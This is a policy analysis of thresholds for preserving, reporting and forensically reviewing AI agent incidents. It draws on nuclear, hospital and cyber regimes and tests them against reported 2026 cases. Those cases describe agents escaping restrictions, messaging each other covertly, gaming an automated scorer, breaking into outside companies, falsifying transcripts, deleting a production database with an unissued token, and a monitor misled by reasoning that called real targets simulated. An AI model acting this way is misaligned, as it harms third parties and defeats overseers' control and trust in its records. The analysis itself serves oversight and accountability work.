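The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects nuclear plants, where an event can hurt nobody and still come close to disaster. It therefore bases its response largely on the chance that an event could have led to core damage, meaning damage to the reactor's fuel. The procedure is in NRC's *Reactive Inspection Decision Basis for Power Reactors* (2023). NRC reissued this part of its manual in May 2025, and its staff were still using the same eight screening questions that November. The procedure has four main steps:

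1. Staff gather the basic facts. Some routine events, such as an uncomplicated reactor shutdown, generally need no further evaluation.
2. For other events, staff answer the eight questions. These include whether the plant lost a safety function, whether its systems interacted in unexpected ways and whether other plants might have the same problem.
3. If any answer is yes, a risk analyst estimates the conditional core damage probability. This is the chance of core damage given what happened and which equipment was unavailable at the time.
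4. Managers use the estimate to choose a response.

| Estimated chance of core damage | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | No additional inspection | Regional managers |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | No additional inspection, or a special inspection | Regional administrator |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Special inspection or augmented inspection team | Regional administrator, after consulting headquarters |
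| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Augmented inspection team or incident investigation team | NRC's executive director for operations |
| Above 1 in 1,000 | Incident investigation team | NRC's executive director for operations |

The options overlap so that managers can allow for uncertainty in the estimate. A special inspection may need only one expert from the regional office. An incident investigation team is made up, as far as possible, of experts who have had no significant role in licensing or inspecting the plant. Under its directive on investigations, NRC (2023) normally gives this team 45 days to report.

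Some events can lead to an inspection without a calculation. Managers consider sending an incident investigation team if an intruder enters a plant's protected area, or if the circumstances are "sufficiently complex, unique, or not well enough understood". The second criterion would be useful for AI agents, because under it, not knowing the cause is a reason to investigate.

Staff must also write down their reasons, generally within seven days, even when they decide against an inspection. After an audit, NRC (2023) added this time limit and agreed to publish non-sensitive decisions.

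### A death that led to no special inspection

One published decision concerns an accident at the Clinton nuclear plant in Illinois on 14 November 2025. One of the two transformers that could supply outside power to the plant's safety equipment was out of service for maintenance. A contract worker died after touching live equipment among the components of the other transformer. The safety equipment lost its outside power, but three emergency diesel generators started as designed and the reactor kept running at 99% power.

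NRC's *MD 8.3 Evaluation Decision Documentation for Reactive Inspection* (2025) reports that staff answered yes to one of the eight questions because the plant had lost a safety function. An analyst modelled the 40 hours without either transformer and estimated that they added a 1.77 × 10⁻⁷ chance of core damage, or about 1 in 5.6 million. The generators had run for longer than the 24 hours the model normally assumes, so the analyst tried higher failure rates, but the result stayed below the threshold. NRC sent no special team and left the follow-up to its ordinary inspections.

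A death would probably have led to an investigation under a trigger based on proven harm. The NRC's scale measures danger to the reactor, and other authorities handle most workplace deaths. A scale for agents that measured only one kind of danger would have the same limitation. For example, a scale based on the chance of a large cyberattack might give a low score to an agent that had ruined a small business.

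NRC's managers signed the Clinton decision 11 days after the event. By then, a company running OpenClaw, which deletes its runtime logs after about a day, could have lost some of the evidence. NRC handles the preservation of evidence separately from its inspection grades. When an event raises significant safety concerns, a regional administrator can issue a letter that commits the plant to precautions, which can cover failed equipment, quarantined areas and the preservation of data.

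### How Veterans Affairs hospitals score an event

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans, uses a scoring system that needs no computer model. Staff rate an event's severity and probability, then look up the combined score in a matrix.

The Betsy Lehman Center, a patient-safety agency in Massachusetts, has adapted the system for other hospitals. Its *Safety assessment code matrix* tells staff to rate an actual injury by the patient's true condition and a near miss by a reasonable worst case. The VA matrix then gives a score from 1 to 3.

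| Probability | Catastrophic | Major | Moderate | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Occasional | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Uncommon | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Remote | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The score determines the type of review, according to a glossary from the VA National Center for Patient Safety. *RCAs in the rehab department* (2022) notes that only events that score 3 receive a full root-cause analysis. In this structured inquiry, a team looks for the underlying causes and recommends changes.

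The Betsy Lehman Center's *Matrix example* scores a fall in which a patient's head struck a hard object. Earlier falls of this kind suggested that the patient could have died, so the potential severity was catastrophic. The evaluator judged the probability to be between occasional and uncommon and chose occasional to be cautious, which gave a score of 3.

The choice between occasional and uncommon made no difference, because every catastrophic event scores 3. The guide calls probability the most subjective part of the score in most cases, but probability decides whether an event reaches 3 only when the severity is major. The estimate of the worst case usually matters much more than the estimate of probability.

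An agent's near miss could score 3 in the same way. If a misspelled name was all that stopped an agent from erasing a company's customer database, the reasonable worst case would be catastrophic and the event would lead to a root-cause analysis.

A cutoff at 3 also limits what researchers can learn. *RCAs in the rehab department* examined 25 reports, in which delays in care and falls were the most common events, but it could not cover incidents that scored too low for a full analysis. If AI companies also kept logs from minor events, researchers could later examine a sample of those logs.

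VA also requires each facility to complete at least eight patient safety analyses a year, even if it has few serious events, according to VA OIG's *Review of Veterans Health Administration’s Multi-Tiered Patient Safety Program* (2023). These can include root-cause analyses and assessments of risks that have not yet caused an incident.

### A duty to preserve data in US cyber law

The NRC and VA grades determine how closely someone examines an event. For a rule about preserving data, a better model is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It requires companies in sectors such as energy, finance and health care to report a significant cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred. They must report a ransom payment within 24 hours. A company that must report must also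 preserve the relevant data.

CISA proposed the detailed rules in April 2024. Companies would have to keep records such as log entries, forensic evidence and messages from the attacker for at least two years after their last required report. They would have to start keeping these records when they reasonably believed that an incident had occurred or when they paid a ransom, whichever came first. The requirement would apply even if CISA did not open an investigation.

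These duties begin only when a final rule takes effect. Congress required CISA to publish one by October 2025, but CISA missed the deadline. The government's September 2025 regulatory agenda set a new target of May 2026.

The act would be an imperfect model for agents because it sets the same fairly high threshold for reporting incidents and for preserving data. Its definition of an incident also requires that something actually jeopardised data or systems "without lawful authority". An attacker's takeover of a power company's agent would probably meet that definition. It is doubtful that the definition would cover an agent deleting records by mistake while using permissions the company had given it.

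### Retention periods for agent logs

Ezell and colleagues propose a graded system for agents. Developers and deployers would keep complete activity logs for a default period and extend it if an incident needed further investigation. They could keep logs for longer from the start when an agent:

- performs a risky task, such as helping someone make financial decisions;
- has powerful tools, such as accounts it can use to make purchases;
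- views dangerous information, such as material about weapons.

A longer default period matters because a hold can save only the logs that still exist when someone notices the damage. Some companies already vary retention this way. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic extended its usual 30-day retention period to as much as two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies.

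The proposal doesn't specify how long the default period should be or who decides to extend it. Pustozerova and colleagues say nobody yet knows how much activity companies need to log before and after an incident to recognise it. They also want companies to store the agent's full context in a tamper-proof form, because an attacker's changes to it may disappear when the run ends.

Zero data retention is a more serious gap because the developer has no logs to preserve. Ezell and colleagues accept that a fuller investigation may then be impossible, and suggest that strict eligibility rules could at least reduce some incidents, such as misuse. A regulator could also require the deployer to keep its own copy of the logs whenever an agent can spend money or change important data.

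### Microsoft's four severity levels

In its *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow*, Microsoft asks companies to classify an incident within 15 minutes, using four levels. The workflow is part of Microsoft's open-source toolkit for governing agents.

| Level | Definition | Time to respond | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0, critical | The agent has harmed people or systems, or is doing so now | Less than 1 hour | Unauthorised financial transactions; a breach of personal data |
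| P1, high | The agent has bypassed a policy and could cause harm | Less than 4 hours | A kill switch that fails; a successful prompt injection |
| P2, medium | The agent has behaved unusually, with no confirmed harm | Less than 24 hours | Unexpected tool calls; gaps in the audit log |
| P3, low | A setting is wrong, with no effect on users | Less than 1 week | A faulty policy rule; missing documentation |

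Only the P0 instructions explicitly prohibit rotating or deleting audit logs. For P1, companies should review the last 24 hours of logs to see how far the problem extends. Under a separate table, companies should collect and preserve evidence for every incident but keep log entries "per retention policy", which might allow routine deletion. Records of approvals and policy decisions get more protection, since companies should keep them until three years after the investigation ends.

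P0 is too high a threshold for preserving logs. After a successful prompt injection, a company could follow the P1 steps and still lose the log that showed where the attacker's instructions came from. Gaps in an audit log are only P2, although they may be a sign of tampering. Microsoft could fix this by moving the instruction about logs from P0 to the procedure for all four levels, or at least the top three. The kill switch and the one-hour call to lawyers could remain at P0, since both disrupt a company far more than keeping a file does.

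### A sample ladder for agents

The ladder below illustrates how separate thresholds might work. It combines triggers from earlier sections with features of the schemes above, and nobody has tested its deadlines or figures.

| | Rung 1: hold | Rung 2: report | Rung 3: forensic review |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Someone restores data an agent could have changed, cancels a credential early or makes a credible complaint; or the agent uses a credential nobody issued to it, alters its logs or attempts an unapproved deletion | The agent alters its logs or enters a system with a credential nobody issued to it; or the event affects 10% of customers, costs €100,000 or could credibly have done either | Someone dies or suffers serious injury; or severe harm was likely and few defences remained; or the first assessment cannot explain a serious event |
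| **Deadline** | 1 hour after the company detects the event or receives the complaint | 5 days after the same moment | The authority decides within 7 days of the report; the team reports within 45 days of starting |
| **Who acts** | The deployer's software, which also alerts the developer and other companies with relevant logs | The deployer and developer report; an analyst at the authority assesses the event | Investigators independent of both companies |
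| **What is kept** | All existing logs from 30 days before the event to 7 days after it, the agent's memory and the model version, for 90 days | The same records, with a sealed copy outside the companies' control, for two years | The same records, plus the scaffolding, the state of the tools and access to the exact model, until three years after the review |

Holds at rung 1 would expire automatically unless the event moved to a higher rung. Scheduled events, such as a backup test or a routine password change, would not count, just as the NRC excludes uncomplicated shutdowns. If the authority decided against a forensic review, it would have to give its reasons in writing.

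The hold begins when the German broker starts to restore its 120,000 client records, without anyone having to judge how serious the deletion is. The deletion affects 24% of the broker's clients, so the broker and the model's developer report it within five days. The analyst then asks what the most credible outcome was and which defences remained. If the broker had tested its backup the week before and the log shows a familiar misreading of the instructions, the case ends. If the backup worked only by luck, or nobody can explain why the agent ran the command, the authority orders a forensic review.

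Cancelling the leaked administrator's password would trigger a hold on the logs, so they would be available if the password turned up in an attack a month later. The broker would also have to report the leak if someone could credibly have used the password to reach a tenth of its clients.

### Complexity and guesswork

Separate thresholds are harder to follow than a single rule. The broker in this example may already have duties under DORA and data protection law, with different definitions and deadlines. A small company without a security team might misclassify events or miss a deadline. The instruction to preserve logs also has to reach every company that has part of the log, and one missed message to the developer could leave a gap that nobody notices until the review. Automating the response at the lowest threshold would help, but it would first require agreement on a standard message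 that different companies' systems can process.

Companies could place too many holds on logs, especially if they give agents access to most of their systems. Storage would still be affordable, but they would keep more private material. They might also treat a hold as a substitute for an investigation and leave the logs unread until they expired. Reviewing a random sample of held logs would make that less likely.

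Estimating potential harm is harder. NRC's analysts have detailed models of each plant, with failure rates for equipment such as generators, but even they cannot always quantify the risk. In November 2024, a faulty sensor at the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan caused a steam valve to open too far during a test, and the reactor rose to 102.8% of its rated power. Operators started to reduce power within two minutes. According to NRC's *MD 8.3 Evaluation Decision Documentation for Reactive Inspection* (2024), the analyst found the risk difficult to quantify and relied on a qualitative judgment that it was not significant.

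No comparable model exists for AI agents, so nobody can calculate the chance that an agent with a stolen password would have emptied a bank account, and a figure like 1 in 5.6 million would be meaningless. VA's broad categories avoid false precision, but two people can imagine very different worst cases. An agent that can run any command on a server could in theory destroy everything on it, so a nervous evaluator might call every mistake catastrophic. A company that wanted to avoid a review might never use that rating.

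Most decisions to hold logs under the ladder depend on recorded events, which limits the damage from bad guesses. Guesses matter more at the upper rungs, where someone can correct them. NRC's decisions on Clinton and D.C. Cook both allow staff to reconsider if new information appears. D.C. Cook had also quarantined both of its sensors of the faulty type, so investigators could still have examined them after NRC decided against a special inspection.

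## Which known incidents each trigger would have caught

Every deadline on the sample ladder starts when a company detects an event or receives a complaint. In the best-documented agent incidents of 2026, this happened anywhere from the same day to about seven months after the event.

### How OpenAI discovered what its agents had done

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted about three days, but OpenAI's agents had been getting around their restrictions since the spring. OpenAI's technical report begins on 8 May, when an agent in training tried and failed to get the internet access it needed to finish a task. Within a week, other agents were leaving each other notes on an internal server that supplied their software packages. People at OpenAI noticed part of the problem three times before the break-in.

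| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet from training runs | An internal team saw the notes and the forbidden connections at around this time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the package server | A monitoring tool raised an alert; responders traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test could continue |
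| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found the takeover, took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 8 July | Found a new way to exchange messages and reach the internet | OpenAI had resumed the tests the day before |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week and disclosed it on 16 July |
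| 19 July | Gained further control inside OpenAI's own systems | A monitoring tool raised another alert, and OpenAI made the connection on 20 July |

On 5 July, OpenAI blocked the routes the agents had used and told the server software's maker about the flaw, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that the agents had built a message board, or why it mattered. OpenAI now concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

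On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked the company whether OpenAI's data was affected. Three days later, while following up the new alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and said it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

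Until then, Hugging Face had known what the intruder had done and which credentials it had touched, but not which model was behind it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to its monitoring system, which uses a language model to pick out real threats from routine security signals. The company learned what the intruder had done by having AI agents work through more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. It used an open-weight model on its own computers because the commercial models it tried first refused to help. Their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

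### What the outside investigators could see

METR and Redwood Research had access to the other half of the evidence during six days of work at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

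Many of these agents had been given hacking tasks that were impossible because of an error in the test. OpenAI's report describes them as looking for the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude, somewhat differently, that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face could not have determined the motive from its own logs, because the evidence was in the agents' messages and reasoning text.

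For the first two visits, OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can miss agents that helped in less obvious ways. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. To check the broader set's coverage, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, although parts of many transcripts were missing.

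Several limits remained:

- The investigators could not question the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search OpenAI's systems themselves. They could ask for more data, and OpenAI often provided it.
- They had no transcripts of the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after that intrusion, so the investigators could not rule out that agents had changed some entries. Agents had also falsified small parts of some transcripts.
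- The transcripts were far too long to read, and the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.
- OpenAI could redact any non-public information and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that, except where they note it, no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions.

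The agreed scope also left out three questions that METR thinks such an investigation should cover: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits for the analysis.

Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

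### Four break-ins found in old transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own hacking tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the review began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set that its first search had missed.

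- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target of the test. In four separate runs, the model took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real and continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public registry. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model then used to go further.
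- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task.

The same outside partner had built all four tests. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations affected in the first three incidents, and neither had noticed anything. The registry's security system had removed the malicious package automatically, but nobody there knew that an Anthropic model had uploaded it.

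According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A later, wider search of hundreds of millions of transcripts found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models appeared to believe that everything they reached was simulated. After looking more closely, it wrote in its September assessment that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed.

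The company's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its original run and made it clearer that the targets were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company now attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. A regulator who closed the case after the July report would have recorded the wrong cause, or at best an incomplete one.

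Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have noticed the three incidents it had studied in depth.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters against hacking in released models | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Checks on the actions of autonomous coding agents | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 55% of actions | Would have denied 7% of actions |
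| Later review of transcripts for sabotage and recklessness | Probably missed; flagged about 1% of actions | Caught; flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Caught, but probably only because the model described the harm |

Companies switch off the first two kinds of monitor during hacking tests because these monitors would constantly interrupt the tests. The most worrying result is the one for Mythos 5 in the last row. Its reasoning text described the environment as simulated, which led the monitor to classify the actions as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, the share of flagged actions rose to about 50%. Monitoring software may therefore need to judge an agent by its recorded actions, as the candidate conduct triggers do.

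The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a related case on 4 August. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

### METR's terms at Anthropic

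METR is also investigating Anthropic's four incidents, on broader terms than it had at OpenAI. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR can see transcripts from before and after the incidents, and Anthropic's employees can share confidential information with it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs.

As of 23 November, METR had not listed a report on the four incidents among its publications. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement in September, they would have ended in early November, so METR may be working under an extension or still preparing its findings. Its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September about the Hugging Face hack and wider patterns in agent incidents. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee reported finding several new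 weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system during three weeks of attacking it.

METR's other published work on Anthropic since September shows how much the terms can vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A law on forensic review would need to specify both what investigators may see and what they may publish.

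### The PocketOS deletion

The break-ins went unnoticed partly because the victims' systems kept working. In late April 2026, however, a coding agent disrupted the systems of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses, according to a public account by its founder, Jer Crane. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, had a problem with its credentials during a routine job in a test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

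Deleting the volume took about nine seconds and removed both the live customer database and its most recent backups. The newest separate copy was about three months old. Railway later recovered the data.

Nobody needed a monitor to discover the deletion. The agent met two of the four candidate conduct triggers because it used a token it hadn't been given for the job and deleted data without approval. A rule limited to permanent losses would have stopped applying once Railway recovered the data.

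### A stress test with ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues have made the most systematic attempt to run real incidents through a set of triggers. Assessors who use their framework for international escalation work through eight criteria:

1. Did AI help to cause the event?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, as many exclude military uses?
3. Is it on the short list for immediate escalation?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that assessors should judge them together?
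5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Does containing it require countries to coordinate?
7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The assessors then escalate the incident, issue an alert or discard it. For each test incident, they asked which criterion would have led to a result and what evidence was available at the time. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

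| Incident | Type of risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to China used Claude Code for espionage | Cyberattack | Escalate |
| Users of Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent | Manipulation | Escalate |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook | Multiple agents | Alert |
| Chatbot users showed signs of psychological harm | Psychological harm | Escalate |
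| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Loss of control | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use ricin | Chemical or biological weapons | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Military | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Public safety | Discard |
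| Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign | Manipulation | Escalate |
| A network of websites planted Russian propaganda in AI training data | Manipulation | Escalate |

Each of the three discarded cases failed an early criterion. Nobody had confirmed that AI played any part in the ricin plot, existing rules excluded the military case, and AI was a possible means of detecting the school shooting, not a cause of it.

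The framework worked best when one serious event had a clear beginning and AI's role was easy to identify. Gomez and colleagues trace its difficulties, and those of current laws, to four design patterns that lead authorities to miss incidents.

A trigger can miss serious incidents if it requires confirmed harm or judges each incident alone. At the peak, Grok's users made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. One image might rate only 2 or 3 on the severity scale, while the whole set would rate 4 or 5. The events at OpenAI, where staff handled the signs in May, June and early July separately, suggest that the same thing can happen inside a company.

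In one of the remaining patterns, nobody can test the threshold in practice, as with the AI Act's threshold of infringing fundamental rights. In the other, authorities apply rules written for single events to continuing conditions, such as psychological harm among chatbot users. In all four patterns, people must collect data and agree on definitions before anyone can tell whether a trigger applies. Gomez and colleagues note that developers hold most of the early evidence and have the least incentive to report it.

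Data from developers would not always be enough. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian campaign, and Gomez and colleagues doubt that even complete access to AI companies' records would have revealed it.

Gomez and colleagues say that ten incidents cannot represent every kind of AI risk and that other assessors might have judged them differently. They also designed the framework they were testing, and no independent list of right answers exists, so a "correct" result is one that matches their own view of the incident.

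Their assessment of the Grok images shows that escalation can depend heavily on judgment. They report that the severity criterion led to escalation once assessors grouped the images together. But when they used the scale's numerical descriptions, the case reached level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none. Only a few of the ten incidents involved agents, and in the espionage case human attackers directed the agent, so the test cannot show how the framework would handle an agent that breaks into a company's systems or deletes a database without being asked.

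### Seven incidents under five rules

The table below applies the five positions to this year's cases. For proven harm, it uses California's definition of a critical safety incident. The proxy and conduct columns use the candidate triggers from earlier sections, and the last column uses the sample ladder. Each date is when someone first knew enough to apply the rule, which may be long after the event.

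| Case | Proven harm | Observable proxy | Dangerous conduct | Wide reporting | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No | 5 July | 5 July, or arguably late May | Late May | Hold on 5 July; report due by 10 July |
| Mythos 5's malicious package | No | Doubtful | 24 July | 24 July | Hold on 24 July; report due by 29 July |
| Opus 4.7 and the research model | No | 27 July or later | 24 July | 24 July | Hold on 24 July; report due by 29 July |
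| Early Opus 4.6, January | No | August or later | August | August | Hold and report in August |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | Probably not | Doubtful | By 4 August | By 4 August | Hold by 4 August |
| PocketOS | No | Late April, the same day | Late April, the same day | Late April, the same day | Hold the same day; report within 5 days |

If California had set a lower threshold that counted any substantial loss, the proven-harm column might have included the Hugging Face attack, but not before 20 July, when OpenAI first had evidence that its own agents were responsible. Before then, Hugging Face could show the damage and OpenAI had records of the cause, but neither could prove both. The same problem would have delayed a report on Anthropic's incidents, because the two victims Anthropic had reached did not know they had been affected.

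When a conduct trigger would have required OpenAI to start a review depends on how much staff must understand about an incident before the rule applies. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account with administrator control, which would be hard to dismiss. On 27 June, they had already linked suspicious activity to agents that were misusing the package server, so a strict rule might have applied then. In late May, a team had seen agents use the internet without permission, which could count as entering a system outside the task, depending on how the rule treated public websites.

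The proxy trigger works surprisingly well in this case. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July, an observable act that required no judgment about the agents' intent. Hugging Face also revoked credentials after the attack, but a hold triggered by that revocation would have preserved only the victim's records.

The proxy entry for Mythos 5's package is also doubtful, because a rule limited to AI agents would not have applied until Anthropic read the transcript. An outside service blocked the agent within about an hour and probably kept a record, but registries routinely remove malicious software, and this one had no evidence that the package came from an AI agent. In the other Anthropic cases, the first observable event would probably have been a victim changing its passwords after Anthropic called. Too little is public about the institute's tests to say whether an outside service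 blocked the model or anyone revoked a credential.

The wide reporting trigger has the earliest date for the Hugging Face case, but that is only the date when someone could have filed a report. An investigator who received a note in May about agents leaving each other messages might have set it aside, just as OpenAI's staff let the test continue in June. The report would have been more useful once it was one of three from the same company in six weeks.

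Under the sample ladder, OpenAI would have had to report the takeover of its server by 10 July, the day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The authority would then have had until 17 July to decide on a review, but the attack was over by then. OpenAI had resumed its tests on 7 July, before any report was due. To prevent the attack, a rule would have had to bar the company from restarting the tests until it could explain what had happened.

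The ladder's hold would also not have covered records that help explain how the July attack began. It covers logs from 30 days before an event, so for the takeover on 26 June it would have started on 27 May. The agents' first notes and first internet access came before that date.

### Triggers that wait for someone to look

Conduct triggers, wide reporting and separate thresholds would all have applied to Anthropic's four incidents at the same time, on 24 July or in August, because that is when Anthropic found them. Even under the strictest conduct rule, the January break-in would have gone unreported for about seven months, and Anthropic would not have broken the rule unless it also required the company to check for incidents.

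A competitor's disclosure, followed by preparations for an outside investigation, led to the discovery. Other organisations searched their records too. METR (2026) said on 31 August that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

Random review is the only part of the five positions that does not depend on an earlier warning, but it would probably have missed these cases. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs. A regulator that randomly selected one run in 10,000 would have had about a 0.06% chance of including at least one of the six. To have a 50% chance, it would have had to select about one run in nine.

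A targeted search is more promising. When one company reports a serious incident, a law could require others running similar tests to search their stored transcripts for the same conduct by a set deadline. Anthropic did such a search voluntarily and had results in a day, though its first search was incomplete. A law could also require continuous monitoring of the riskiest agents, including those running with their usual safeguards switched off.

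Both would depend on how long companies keep transcripts when nothing seems wrong. A preservation hold could not have protected the record of the January break-in, because nobody yet knew it had happened. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 30 days, the search that began on 23 July would have reached back only to 23 June and missed the January break-in and anything from April.

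## How many reviews each threshold would produce

The comparison above covers only incidents that somebody found and made public. Before choosing a rule, a regulator would want to know how many similar events are never made public, because that determines whether investigators receive ten cases a year or ten thousand.

### Why a count of events is not enough

Suppose one company reports 50 unapproved deletions by its agents in a month, over 50 million completed runs, and another reports five over 50,000 runs. The second company's rate is one deletion per 10,000 runs, compared with one per million at the first. A regulator who had only the deletion counts would inspect the first company, even though the second has the higher rate.

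The base rate also determines how much work a trigger creates. If agents complete *N* runs a day and a share *b* of them meet the trigger, it should produce *N* × *b* reviews a day. If use doubles, the number of reviews doubles too, even if agents behave as before.

Both numbers need a consistent unit. Companies publish rates per run, per session or per completion (a single model response). If a run contains 100 completions, a problem in one of every 10,000 completions could affect as many as one run in 100. Events are also hard to count. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count a recurring failure, as one incident or many, as an open problem. Anthropic treated four runs that attacked the same company as one incident.

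### What the incident databases count

Public collections of AI incidents are the obvious place to look for a base rate. Four of the best known differ in what they include.

| Collection | What it counts | Where its records come from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system | Media reports and public submissions |
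| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | Events that led to harm under the OECD's definition, and hazards that could have | News articles |
| AIAAIC Repository | Sudden events that become public and cause or could cause harm | Public reports and submissions |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | The AI Incident Database's records, sorted into further categories | The AI Incident Database |

By the end of July 2026, the AI Incident Database had numbered its incidents up to 1618. Booth (2026) reports that incidents in the database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already exceeded the 2024 total. But the number added each quarter depends partly on where the editors look. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 108 new incidents from November 2025 to January 2026. The database added 109 from February to April, when Atherton was searching Balkan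 news sources for incidents it had missed. Atherton counted 148 from May to July, some of which came from older reporting and a concentrated set of articles from Kosovo.

The OECD's collection is about eleven times as large. In mid-September 2026 it listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards, and the newest was a warning by China's security minister about threats from AI. Much of the difference in size comes from how the OECD collects its data. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a service processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event.

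The OECD calculates incidents as a share of all AI events in the news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation on the monitor, describes this share as stable, but the monitor's page describes it as falling. Either trend could occur whether the risk per run rose or fell, because journalists' interest in AI does not track the number of runs.

None of this gives a reliable figure for agents. Pustozerova and colleagues write that a large fraction of AI incidents involve large language models and agents, but that group also includes ordinary chatbots. They plot agent incidents from a separate dataset against the OECD's total. In an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, the most common purpose of the AI systems was making deepfake videos, which has little to do with agent actions such as deleting files. Only 2% of the recorded incidents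 happened before a system's release, although several of the most serious agent incidents of 2026 happened during testing.

The severity scales are no easier to combine. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of them to all its records. One scheme, from CSET, separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur. The MIT tracker uses language models to grade the severity of harm, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), but it grades the same records as the database.

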